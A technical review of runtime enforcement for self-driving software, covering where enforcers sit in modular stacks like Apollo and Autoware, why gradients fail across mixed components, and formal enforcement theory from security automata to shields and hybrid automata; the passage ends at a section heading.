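# Runtime enforcement of safety properties on driving systems with mixed, black-box and nondifferentiable components

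## Driving stacks and the idea of runtime enforcement

Runtime enforcement is a software engineering technique for keeping a running system within stated requirements. A separate program checks the system's output before it takes effect and changes it if it would break a requirement, ideally by no more than necessary. On a self-driving car, the requirement might be to stop at red lights or keep clear of pedestrians, and the output is a planned path or a command to the steering and brakes.

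A typical driving system combines neural networks with hand-written rules, search algorithms and sometimes closed products from a supplier. Engineers can rarely retrain or rewrite all of it to obey one more rule, but they can often put a checking program between its parts.

Runtime enforcement is easiest in a modular driving stack, where the software is split into perception, prediction, planning and control modules that exchange messages. The two best-known open-source examples are Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, which the Autoware Foundation maintains. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the modules in both as loosely coupled, so a new module can be inserted between two existing ones without changing their internal logic.

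### One planning cycle

A cycle begins with raw data from cameras, radar and LiDAR, which scans with a laser and returns a cloud of points. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the default chain in version 2.0.0. A neural network called CenterPoint detects objects in the point cloud, out to about 77 metres ahead, behind and to each side, while a clustering algorithm groups nearby points into objects the network may have missed. A tracker then matches detections over time, gives each object an identity, estimates its velocity and publishes the result ten times a second. The prediction module projects each object's motion forward along the lanes of a stored map. A separate chain of networks finds traffic lights in the camera images and classifies their colours and arrows.

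The planner receives a list of objects. In Autoware's *Perception* interface, each object has an identifier, a probability that it exists, probabilities for classes such as car, bicycle or pedestrian, a shape, and a position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties. Each also has one or more predicted paths, which are series of future positions with a confidence attached. The traffic-light message contains the colour, the arrow shape, whether the lamp is flashing, and a confidence. The interfaces inside such pipelines are often simple bounding boxes that a person can interpret, according to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, and an outside program can interpret them too.

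The planning module combines this list with the map, the route and the car's own position and speed. Its main output is a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions, velocities and accelerations for the car to follow. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers 10 seconds, with a point every 0.1 second. The module sends commands for turn signals and hazard lights as separate messages.

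Sun and colleagues give a small example of a plan with five points, where a real plan would have hundreds. The table below shows their planned trajectory alongside the predicted state of the traffic light ahead.

| Time (s) | Planned position along the road (m) | Planned speed (m/s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Predicted light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.01 | 44 | green |
| 2 | 13.34 | 6.13 | 30.66 | yellow |
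| 4 | 24.83 | 5.44 | 19.17 | yellow |
| 6 | 35.85 | 5.09 | 8.15 | yellow |
| 8 | 44.75 | 3.89 | −0.75 | red |

At 8 seconds the light is red and the car is 0.75 metres past the stop line, still moving at almost 4 metres per second. The plan alone looks cautious because the car slows down throughout, so detecting the problem requires both the plan and the light prediction.

The control module turns the trajectory into commands. In Autoware's *Control component design*, the default steering controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly solves a small optimisation over the car's expected motion. A simpler feedback controller handles speed. Autoware's *Control* interface defines the resulting message, which contains a target tyre angle and its rate of change, and a target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter converts these into pedal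 positions with lookup tables, and the manufacturer's electronics, such as anti-lock brakes, act last.

### Mixed parts and black boxes

Planning adds more components to a cycle that has already passed through neural networks, a clustering algorithm, a tracker, an optimiser and lookup tables. Autoware's planner loads separate rule modules for crosswalks, intersections, stop lines and other situations, runs an optimiser to shape the path, and uses a different planner in parking areas. A switch selects between lane driving and parking, and a state machine moves the vehicle between stopped, autonomous and remotely operated modes. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* describes an older planner that interleaves "deciders" for traffic rules, path and speed with two kinds of optimisation: dynamic programming, which searches a discrete set of options, and quadratic programming, which refines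 a smooth curve. "Heterogeneous" here refers to this mixture. Several of these parts also block gradients, the derivative information that neural networks learn from.

Some parts may also be closed. Autoware's design lets a company replace one planning module, a whole sub-component or the entire planner with a third-party product if the interfaces stay the same. The controller specification for Autoware.Auto, a predecessor project, allowed a "software black box" that met the stated inputs, outputs and behaviours.

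A black-box component is one whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings are unavailable or unused. Apollo's source code is public, but Sun and colleagues treated its planner and controller as black boxes because they judged that accounting for how the planned variables depend on one another would almost amount to rebuilding the planner. A method that needs only the messages is also more likely to keep working after a software update.

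### End-to-end models

The main alternative to the modular stack is the end-to-end driving model, a trained network or jointly trained chain of networks that maps sensor data to a trajectory or command. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace its appeal to weaknesses at the interfaces between modules. Engineers may tune a detector on measures that have little to do with good planning, and a planner that receives only a list of bounding boxes cannot use anything else in the image.

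An end-to-end driving model can still have distinct internal stages. Guan and colleagues cite UniAD, which has stages for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. They count it as end-to-end because its designers organised all of those stages around the final plan. The information passed between stages may be learned features with no agreed meaning, which an outside enforcer cannot easily check. The final trajectory is still readable, so a checker can be placed after the model's output.

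According to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, the rule-based planner is still the default in version 2.0.0, but a user can choose a learned one, the Diffusion Planner, at launch. Trajectories from either planner pass through the same validation step before they reach control. The Diffusion Planner takes tracked objects from the perception module, so it is better described as a learned part of a modular stack than as an end-to-end model. The design also includes a selector that would safety-check and rank candidate trajectories from several planners at once, but version 2.0.0 does not launch it.

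### Testing, monitoring and enforcing

A trace is the sequence of recorded or predicted values against which a property is checked. The table above is a short predicted trace. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation of it shows in a finite stretch of behaviour. "The car is never past the stop line while approaching on red" is a safety property, and the last row of the table is enough to show a violation. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because the car might still arrive however long it has been driving. Adding a deadline makes it one, because the property is violated if the deadline passes before the car arrives.

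A monitor checks a trace against a property. An enforcer combines a monitor with a component that changes the system's output when the monitor predicts a violation.

Runtime monitoring and enforcement differ from testing before release. Developers test driving software by reconstructing real accidents or generating dangerous scenarios in a simulator. Such tests can expose many faults cheaply but, as Sun and colleagues argue, a car on the road may still meet situations outside the tested set. A monitor or enforcer examines the situation the car is actually in, but it must reach a verdict while the car is moving, from whatever information is available at that moment.

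A single configuration setting can turn a monitor into an enforcer. Autoware's *Planning Validator* is the last node in the planning component. It checks, among other things, the age and shape of the trajectory and the risk of collision at intersections and from behind. With the default setting, 0, it acts as a monitor, publishing an invalid trajectory unchanged and reporting the problem. Settings 1 and 2 make it an enforcer, but the documentation describes them inconsistently. In the text, setting 1 stops publishing and setting 2 sends the last valid trajectory. In the parameter table, setting 1 sends the last valid trajectory and setting 2 does the same with a gentle stop. An integrator would have to check the code before relying on either setting.

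A report can still lead to action elsewhere. Autoware can respond to hazardous events with a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as an emergency stop or a pull-over to the shoulder. In Apollo, a module called Monitor supervises the other modules and the hardware, and another called Guardian intervenes when Monitor detects a failure. This arrangement catches broken components, but not a planner that is working normally and produces the plan in the table. Catching that requires a property about the driving itself.

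### The enforcement loop and where it sits

An enforcer usually occupies one or both of two places in the stack:

```
sensors → perception → prediction → planning → [ENFORCER] → control → [ENFORCER] → vehicle
```

At either place, the enforcer runs the same loop of intercepting, predicting, checking, correcting and forwarding. In the red-light example, an enforcer placed after planning intercepts the trajectory on its way to the controller. It builds a trace from the planned positions, the predicted state of the light and the predicted motion of other road users, then checks the trace and finds the violation at 8 seconds. It corrects the plan, for instance by making the car brake earlier, and forwards it in the original message format, so the controller needs no modification. If the check finds no violation, the enforcer forwards the trajectory unchanged. The loop repeats when the next plan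 arrives.

After planning, the enforcer has several seconds of intended motion to check, so it can detect a problem early and fix it mildly, by slowing the vehicle or shifting its path a little. But some information is not yet available. In the Apollo versions that Sun and colleagues used, the state of the fog lights and hazard flashers became known only once the control module had generated its commands, so their check of the plan had to leave those values open. Correcting the plan also corrects the vehicle's movement only if the controller follows it.

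An enforcer placed after the control module receives a single command for the present moment. It is the last component before the vehicle interface, so it can change steering, acceleration or lights directly. But to predict where the car will be in three seconds, it also needs the positions of other road users from elsewhere in the stack and a vehicle model, which is a set of equations that predict how the vehicle moves under given commands.

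Without those inputs, it can enforce only narrow properties. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, for example, selects one command source (the autonomous controller, an external operator or the emergency handler) and clips its commands to limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and steering. It also publishes a notice when clipping is active, and its developers treat frequent clipping as a sign that the controller may need tuning. The gate does not receive detected objects as input, so although it can block a sudden, sharp turn of the wheel, it would let through a smooth turn towards a cyclist.

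The two positions complement each other, and REDriver, the enforcement system Sun and colleagues built for Apollo, uses both. It repairs the plan first, then checks the remaining commands.

### What an enforcer depends on

Leaving the modules unchanged means the enforcer has to do a good deal more work. It needs a readable interface, and the quantity in a rule is often not a field in any message. To obtain the speed of "the vehicle ahead" at a future time, Sun and colleagues had to take the car's planned position at that time and search every other vehicle's predicted path to find which vehicle would be in front. The enforcer also needs a property stated precisely enough to compute. For example, a traffic law that forbids passing a red light does not specify how near the line counts as being at it, or how slow counts as stopped.

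The enforcer's predictions usually come from the same perception and prediction modules that the planner used. If those modules missed a pedestrian, the planner and the enforcer are both likely to be wrong in the same way. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data, but they allow for some error in the predictions by intervening when the margin becomes small, before the predicted trace breaks the rule.

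Finally, the enforcer needs authority to override, which depends on where it is connected as well as on its settings. In Autoware, commands from a remote operator enter at the command gate, so an enforcer placed after planning never receives them. None of these requirements involves a derivative of the planner or the detector, which is a considerable advantage for a stack built from such different parts.

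## Where gradients stop in a modular stack

A gradient describes how a small change in each of a system's inputs or settings would change its output. Engineers use gradients in three main ways to make driving systems safer. The most direct is to train a neural network on a safety loss, a number that grows as the driving becomes more dangerous. The gradient shows which way to adjust each of the network's weights to lower the loss. Adversarial training uses gradients first to find the small input disturbance that does the most harm, then to train the network on the disturbed input. Gradient-based failure search keeps the network fixed and uses gradients to change the surrounding traffic step by step until the car crashes in simulation.

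All of these need a gradient through the entire stack, because danger appears in the car's motion, at the end, while the weights and inputs to change are near the beginning.

### The chain rule across the modules

In a simplified stack, each module passes one message to the next:

```
x → perception → o → prediction → q → planning → τ → control → u → vehicle → s → L
```

Here x is the sensor data, o the list of objects, q their predicted paths, τ the planned trajectory, u the commands, s the car's motion, and L the safety loss computed from that motion. If θ stands for the weights of the perception network, the chain rule of calculus gives their effect on the loss as a product:

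```
dL/dθ = dL/ds · ds/du · du/dτ · dτ/dq · dq/do · do/dθ
```

Each factor is a matrix showing how each number in one message changes with each number in the previous message. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, multiplies the factors from the left, starting at the loss. Adversarial training and failure search change the input, so the last factor becomes do/dx.

A single zero factor in the chain-rule product makes the whole product zero, so the weights receive no correction, usually without an error message. An undefined factor makes the product undefined too.

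In real stacks, a planner often uses objects' current positions as well as their predicted paths, so information reaches the plan by two routes. The full derivative is the sum of the products of derivatives along each route, so a zero on one route removes only that route's contribution. Training can then continue with part of the gradient missing, which is harder to notice than a complete block.

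Even ordinary factors cause trouble when many are multiplied together. The car's state at each moment depends on its state a moment earlier, so backpropagating through a 5-second simulation in steps of 0.1 second multiplies 50 factors. If each were 0.9, the product would be about 0.005, and if each were 1.1, it would be about 117. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool, 2024) describes this problem of vanishing and exploding gradients. Its training method does not pass gradients back through earlier simulator states.

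### A threshold at 0.50

Suppose a detector gives an object ahead a score of 0.48, and the car brakes only for scores above 0.50. The braking output is 0 for scores up to 0.50 and 1 for scores above it, so its derivative at 0.48 is zero, even though raising the score by just over 0.02 would make the car brake. Training with this gradient leaves the detector unchanged, even if its low score caused a collision.

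The usual workaround is to replace the step with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

```
braking = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (score − 0.50)))
```

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 20, a score of 0.48 gives a derivative of about 4.8, which is plenty for training. But it describes a softened car that brakes at 40% of full force for a doubtful object, and the real car does not brake at all. A steeper curve is closer to the real rule, but its gradient eventually disappears:

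| Steepness k | Braking at a score of 0.48 | Derivative at a score of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.000002 |
| True threshold | 0% | 0 |

The score in this example is close to the threshold. For an object that scores 0.30, the derivative is only 0.35 at k = 20 and practically zero at k = 200.

### Other places where the signal stops

Object detectors often report the same car several times, in slightly different boxes. A clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. Gradients can reach the coordinates of the surviving box, but a deleted box receives none, even if it was more accurate. When two pedestrians walk close together, a slight shift can push the overlap of their boxes past the limit, and the clean-up step then drops one pedestrian from the output.

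The tracker usually matches new detections to known objects by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. Small movements leave the pairing unchanged until, at some point, it switches and the estimated velocities jump. Two cyclists who cross paths can exchange identities and appear to reverse direction. The gradient describes the effect of small changes within the current pairing and contains no information about whether that pairing was right.

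State machines hold a label such as "stopped" or "driving" and change it when a condition becomes true. No values lie between labels, so there is nothing to differentiate. The label persists, so a wrong switch can affect the car many cycles later.

A discrete search compares a finite set of options and returns the one with the lowest cost. If overtaking a parked van costs 10.0 and waiting behind it costs 10.1, small changes in these costs don't affect the choice until waiting has the lower cost, when the choice switches abruptly. The lowest cost itself changes continuously, with a corner at the switch. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) uses this property by writing the cost of the best path as the sum of the costs of its steps. Slightly raising the cost of a step on the path raises the total by the same amount,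 while slightly raising the cost of any other step has no effect. This gives a subgradient, a substitute for the derivative that also works at corners, which lets a network that estimates costs learn through a shortest-path search even though the path itself still changes abruptly.

*Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021) identified planning as the main place where gradients stop. It described perception and prediction as already differentiable, while planners still combined a global search with local optimisation of a hand-designed cost. The neural networks inside perception are differentiable, but the clean-up and matching steps around them block gradients too.

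Even software designed to be differentiable can lack useful derivatives. Nachkov et al. found that many of the derivatives from Waymax, a differentiable driving simulator, were useless. The derivative of a vehicle's future position with respect to a traffic light or the road map is zero, because the simulated motion depends only on equations of motion. The collision and off-road checks return true or false, so they provide no useful gradient. The researchers also had to adjust the vehicle equations, for instance by adding a small constant inside a square root, whose derivative is infinite at zero.

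### Closed code, timing and guarantees

There are four obstacles to enforcing safety with gradients in a modular stack. Some components have no derivatives, some have inaccessible code, some run asynchronously, and gradients provide no guarantee even where they exist. Removing one obstacle usually leaves the others.

An integrator cannot backpropagate through a supplier's component delivered only as a compiled program, even if the component is a neural network that is differentiable throughout. The integrator can instead estimate the derivative by running the component twice with slightly different inputs and dividing the change in output by the change in input. In the braking example, changing the input by 0.01 gives an estimate of 0 and changing it by 0.03 gives 33, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the change. The method also needs an extra run for each number in the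 input, and a LiDAR scan contains many thousands.

Asynchronous execution also makes the stack hard to differentiate. The chain rule treats the stack as one function that runs in a fixed order, but in a vehicle the modules run at different rates, and each reads the latest message it has received. The same sensor data can therefore lead to a different plan if the processor is busier and the planner uses an older list of objects. An engineer could log which messages each module used and differentiate that run, but the resulting gradient would not account for runs with different timing.

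The last obstacle seems to me the most important for safety. A gradient gives a direction of improvement near the training examples, and training follows it to reduce the average loss. Individual cases can remain dangerous or become worse even while the average loss falls.

In *LoRD*, Diehl, Karkus and colleagues (2024) adapted a differentiable stack trained on driving in Boston and Pittsburgh to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Their method improved the Singapore driving score by 9.93% over ordinary retraining. They still found a large gap between open-loop tests, which compare a plan with a recording, and closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car carries out the plan. The network version with the lowest open-loop error was not the best choice for closed-loop driving, so they used a different one for those tests.

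*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD. The method adds noise at the input of each internal stage and uses the combined loss of all stages to find the most harmful noise, which requires gradients through the entire model. Under the strongest attack tested, UniAD's average planning error fell from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, but its error on undisturbed images rose from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. VAD's error under the same attack fell less, from 1.35 to 1.24 metres, and its error on undisturbed images rose more, from 0.73 to 1.08 metres. These results are worthwhile for UniAD at least, but an average error of 1.78 metres is far from a safety guarantee.

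### Stacks built to pass gradients

Several groups have responded by rebuilding parts of the stack so that gradients can pass. Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022), in *DiffStack*, kept a hand-written planner and controller and connected them to a neural network that predicts how other vehicles will move. The planner generates candidate trajectories and gives each a cost for collision risk, distance from the goal, lane position and control effort. Selecting the cheapest is a discrete step, so for training they replaced it with a probability for each candidate:

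```
p(n) = exp(−β · C(n)) / sum of exp(−β · C) over all candidates
```

C(n) is the cost of candidate n, and β sets how strongly the probabilities favour low-cost candidates. If continuing costs 1.0 and braking costs 1.2, then with β = 5 the braking plan has a probability of 27%, and a small cut in its cost raises that probability. When driving, the planner still selects the lowest-cost candidate. The controller refines that trajectory by solving a series of simpler optimisation problems. Karkus and his co-authors derived the controller's gradient from the mathematical conditions that hold at the solution, and passed no gradient back when the solver failed to converge.

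DiffStack was tested on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, and each plan was scored against what the other vehicles did next. Training the predictor through the planner and controller improved the score by 15.5% over training it on prediction accuracy alone. It also closed 39% of the gap to a stack that knew the other vehicles' future paths. Another experiment introduced a fault by shifting all the prediction targets by 1 metre. The ordinary stack then planned worse than one that ignored the predicted vehicle, while DiffStack did about as well as the ordinary stack had done without the fault.

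The safety benefit is less clear. In closed-loop simulation, DiffStack had a much lower total cost than the ordinary stack, but its collision cost was slightly higher (−8.20 against −8.21, where lower is better). Much of the gain came from keeping to the lane. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so the test could not show how they would react to the car. Karkus and colleagues also used annotated positions in place of perception. No gradient from the control loss reached the part that generates candidate trajectories, so training the predictor this way can change which candidate is chosen but cannot add a safe trajectory that is missing from the list.

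Later planners take a similar approach. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a differentiable optimiser as the planner and found that joint training beat separate training in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) passes gradients to the predicted trajectories, the cost weights and the initial plan. It uses different prediction procedures in training and operation to keep the gradient path explicit, so the function being trained again differs somewhat from the one used for driving.

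#### From LiDAR to steering

Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, covered a path from sensor to steering command on a small-scale race car. A neural network estimates the car's position from a LiDAR scan and the previous position. A hand-written rule called the Stanley controller then steers the car along a stored path:

```
steering angle = k_h · heading error + arctan(k_e · sideways error / speed)
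```

The constants k_h and k_e set how strongly the car responds to each error. The formula is smooth while the car is moving, so the gradient of the path error can pass back through a simple vehicle model and the steering rule into the network. After 30 laps of this training on each of six simulated tracks, the average distance from the path had fallen by 10% to 77%, with a mean of 45.6%. On one real track it fell from 20.2 to 10.0 centimetres. The stack had no obstacle detection, prediction of other vehicles or online planning, so it lacked most of the components that block gradients in a road car.

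After this training, the network produced whichever position estimate led to the best steering, which was not necessarily the car's true position. An enforcer that read this output could therefore build its trace from a false position. Jahncke and Betz ran an unmodified copy of the network alongside the retrained one so that they would still know where the car was. DiffStack had a related problem. Training its predictor on planning and control alone made its probabilities fit the recorded motion much worse, but adding the prediction loss back solved this.

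#### Control in the loop and surrogate gradients

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, extended the gradient to the car's engine, brakes and steering. Their system, DIVA, joins an end-to-end driving network to a learned controller and a detailed vehicle model, which includes actuator delays, limits on steering speed and the effect of gear changes. Parts of this model have zero gradient. When the car is standing still, for example, braking slightly harder changes nothing. The researchers note that this would stop learning exactly where the vehicle pulls away and comes to a halt.

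Their remedy is a surrogate gradient, which replaces the true derivative during training. They used a version called a straight-through estimator, which leaves the original function unchanged in the forward pass and uses a slope of 0.1 in the backward pass where the true slope is zero. In the braking example, this would give the detector a training signal without introducing partial braking. However, the engineer would choose the size of the signal, so it would no longer measure how the car responds.

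On the 220 simulated routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, DIVA achieved a driving score of 86.7, compared with 83.3 for an established network with a conventional controller. DIVA's jointly trained planner scored 83.8 when Wang and colleagues paired it with the conventional controller, so most of the gain came from the new controller.

They also varied how much of the controller's gradient reached the planner and tested each setting on 52 harder routes. The default setting, which passed 10% of the gradient, scored 69.3. Passing the full gradient distorted the planned route and lowered the score to 60.7, a statistically significant drop. Blocking the gradient entirely scored 65.5, but the difference from the default was within the noise, so it is uncertain whether the planner benefited from this gradient at all.

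DIVA also addresses part of the timing problem. The expert recordings had 4 samples a second and the controller ran 20 times a second, so the training method interpolates commands between samples. Coarsening both the commands and the vehicle model to 4 steps a second lowered the score on the harder routes to 48.5. To handle slow perception, the system stores the last perception output and reruns only the controller. The perception network stayed frozen, the hand-written rules and safety logic stayed outside the training, and all the driving was in simulation.

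### Searching for failures without a gradient

Failure search does not need gradients if the system can be run many times. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) treats complete LiDAR-based driving systems as black boxes. The method starts from a recorded traffic scene, changes the path of a nearby vehicle within physical limits, and recomputes the LiDAR data to match. It then runs the driving system, scores the resulting plan for collisions and other faults, and uses the score to select the next change.

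One study compared several search methods on a driving system called P3. In the original scenes, 8.5% of P3's plans led to a collision within five seconds.

| Search method | Runs of the driving system | Collision rate in the scenes found |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Gradient estimation (NES) | 400 | 19.1% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
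| Gradient estimation (Bandit-TD) | 100 | 14.6% |

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score from the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one. AdvSim attributes the method's lead to the search varying only a few quantities and to the score not changing smoothly with them. This lack of smoothness hinders methods that estimate a gradient from samples.

Retraining P3 on scenes of this kind reduced its collision rate in adversarial scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%, so more than half of those collisions remained. In the original scenes, the rate fell from 8.5% to 7.3%. These figures probably overstate how often the system would crash in continuous driving, because the test ran a single five-second plan without letting it replan.

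A threshold or a closed interface may make gradient-based attacks fail in testing, and a developer could mistake this for robustness. Security researchers use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence hides the gradients an attack would follow but leaves the weakness in place. An attacker can still query the system repeatedly, use a surrogate gradient for the blocked step, or prepare the attack on a similar model and transfer it.

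Zhang and colleagues tested transferred attacks on models without adversarial training. UniAD's average planning error rose from 1.08 metres to between 1.93 and 2.23 metres, depending on which model they used to prepare the attack. The largest increase was about three quarters of what an attacker with full gradient access could cause. VAD was more resistant, and two of the three transferred attacks barely changed its error. Dangerous traffic scenes also transfer between systems. Scenes that AdvSim found by testing P3 caused a different system, PLT, to collide in 22.2% of cases, compared with 12.1% in the original scenes. An attacker can also probe an enforcer's own thresholds, so they offer no better protection.

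### The stack, the property and the vehicle model

An engineer might want to differentiate three things in a driving system. The derivative of the stack measures how its output changes with its weights or sensor data. The derivative of the safety property measures how much safer a trajectory becomes when one of its points moves. The derivative of the vehicle model measures how the car's motion changes with the command.

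Enforcement can use derivatives of the safety property and of a vehicle model without needing the derivative of the stack. In the red-light example, the planned position at 8 seconds is 0.75 metres past the stop line. Moving that point back by 1 metre improves the margin by 1 metre, and this rate of change is the derivative of the property. In a basic vehicle model, extra braking of 0.1 metres per second squared, held for 8 seconds, shortens the distance travelled by ½ × 0.1 × 8² = 3.2 metres. The car would then be 2.45 metres short of the line at 8 seconds, although it would still need to stop before reaching it. Neither calculation depends on how the planner produced the trajectory.

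Some enforcers rely on these derivatives. REDriver uses the gradient of a formula to repair a plan, and barrier functions, which keep a system's state inside a safe region, use a vehicle model to limit commands. Others, such as an enforcer that only switches to a backup manoeuvre, need no derivative.

The vehicle model is usually the easier of the two to differentiate, because engineers can write it to be differentiable. Nachkov and colleagues trained controllers by passing gradients through a simple vehicle model. In the best of 32 attempts per scene, these controllers had an overlap rate with other road users of about 8%, compared with about 25% for controllers that had learned to copy recorded actions. A more realistic model can bring back some of the same problems, as DIVA's flat regions show.

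A safety property that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" is also a threshold, so, like the detector's threshold, it has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. To calculate which way to correct a trajectory, an enforcer needs a property that also returns a number, such as the metres left before the stop line.

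## Stating a property that can be checked and enforced

A score such as the metres left before the stop line helps an enforcer only if the enforcer can keep the property true. The theory of which properties a monitor can enforce began in computer security, where the monitor can usually just stop the program.

### Halting and editing a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe a program one step at a time and terminate it just before it breaks a rule. He wrote each rule as a security automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step. Reading a file moves it to another state, which has no move for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

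Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has access to past steps but not future ones, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will correct it, because the program might end first. These monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but halting the program does not stop the user's waiting time from increasing, since "the passage of time cannot be stopped". A monitor can enforce the rule if it counts program steps instead of seconds, because halting the program also stops the count.

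Similarly, a moving car keeps going when its planner is halted, covering almost 14 metres every second at 50 km/h. Stopping in a fast lane or on a level crossing can also be more dangerous than continuing.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor more ways to intervene by treating it as an editor of the program's stream of actions. Their truncation automaton can only halt the program, much like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can also add them, and an edit automaton can do both.

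An enforcer can be judged by its soundness and transparency. Soundness means that its output always satisfies the property. Transparency means that it leaves behaviour alone when that behaviour is already safe, or at least preserves the behaviour's meaning. Soundness is easy to achieve without transparency, since an enforcer that discarded every plan and kept the car parked would be sound for most rules of the road.

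The benefit of letting an enforcer edit actions depends on how strictly transparency is defined. Under the strict definition, the enforcer must output each action of a valid sequence before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for programs that can take any actions in any order, every kind of automaton then enforces exactly the safety properties, so editing adds nothing. Under a looser definition, the enforcer may output any sequence with the same effect as the original. In one of their examples, cable car passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown one, an insertion automaton can add the action of showing it to the driver. If the passenger shows it later anyway, the output is still acceptable, because showing a ticket twice has the same effect as showing it once.

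The looser reading also lets an enforcer delay an action until it is clear whether the action was needed. This can work for a computer login, but a brake command released a second late has a different effect from one released on time. Delay clearly changes the meaning of actions in driving, and Ligatti and colleagues regard the strict reading as often the right one in such cases.

Several of Schneider's monitors can run together and enforce all their rules at once, because stopping a program earlier never breaks a safety property. Enforcers that change a car's behaviour can't always be combined this way, because a correction for one rule may break another.

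An enforcer also controls only part of what happens on the road. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) distinguishes actions that a monitor can both insert and block, only insert, only block, or only observe. An enforcer placed after planning can both insert and block planned speeds, but it can only observe the colour of a traffic light. Braking is in the insert-only group for an emergency system that can add braking but cannot release the driver's brake. No enforcer can guarantee that a pedestrian never comes within a metre of the car, because the pedestrian can walk up to it while it is parked.

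### Shields for systems that must respond at once

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses systems that must produce an output at every time step. Its shield reads the system's inputs and outputs and replaces a wrong output within the same step. It cannot halt the system, or add or delete time steps. It works with black-box components. The shield was designed for hardware circuits, but a driving system must also produce an output at every step.

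One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. If the farm road has green and the controller wrongly outputs green for both, the shield can either keep the farm road green and the highway red, or turn both red. Both corrections are safe, but the shield cannot determine which output the controller should have produced. It therefore tracks both possibilities and uses later outputs to narrow them down.

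The shield must also interfere as little as possible. Bloem and colleagues defined this as deviating from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after an error. If the controller makes another error during that period, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer minimises its changes. Their software generated a shield with k = 1 for the crossing in a fraction of a second, although the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the rules.

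A shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable, which can be well before the violation occurs. To find that point, the method treats enforcement as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the shield chooses the outputs. It calculates the states from which the shield can avoid a violation whatever the inputs. The shield then corrects the first output that would take the system outside this set. A car that is 5 metres from a red light and travelling at 50 km/h has not broken any rule yet, but it is outside the set because no ordinary car can stop in that distance.

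### Hybrid automata and cruise control

The shield's game has a finite number of states, whereas a car's position and speed vary continuously. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses hybrid automata to extend enforcement to continuous motion. A hybrid automaton has modes, such as accelerating, cruising and braking. Each mode has equations for how speed and distance change, and a condition that must hold while the car stays in that mode. Other conditions determine when the car may switch modes.

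The enforcer receives one command per second from a controller and can forward, suppress or delay it. Between commands, it predicts the motion and can insert its own command at the moment a mode's condition would fail. Soundness therefore has to hold at every instant, including between commands. An enforcer exists only if every safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state. The method works only for classes of hybrid automata whose future states software can calculate.

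Sarwar and colleagues tested the enforcer on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The car had to stay more than 10 metres behind a lead car travelling at a constant 50 km/h. The car started 95 metres behind at 10 m/s. Without an enforcer, commands from a faulty controller eventually brought it closer than 10 metres. The table shows where the enforcer changed these commands.

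| Time (s) | Controller's command | Gap (m) | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | accelerate | 98.89 | hold the command back |
| 1.29 | none | 100.02 | release the delayed command |
| 5.22 | none | 99.98 | insert "cruise" |
| 9.00 | accelerate | 79.17 | suppress the command |
| 10.67 | none | 69.99 | insert "decelerate" |

The enforcer forwarded the acceleration commands at 2 and 3 seconds without changing them. When the run ended at 15 seconds, the gap was still about 56 metres and the car was slowing down. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, which is short compared with the one-second interval.

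The test covers only one sequence of commands and a lead car that never brakes. It also shows that transparency depends on how engineers write the property. At 1 second, the enforcer delayed an acceleration even though the gap was almost 99 metres and growing because the lead car was faster. At that distance, the researchers' own formula for the highest safe speed gives about 35 m/s, assuming braking of 6 m/s², and the following car was travelling at 10 m/s. The delay was necessary only because their automaton forbids accelerating with a gap below 100 metres. The enforcer was transparent with respect to that automaton, but it changed behaviour that already satisfied the plain rule of staying more than 10 metres away.

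### Signal temporal logic

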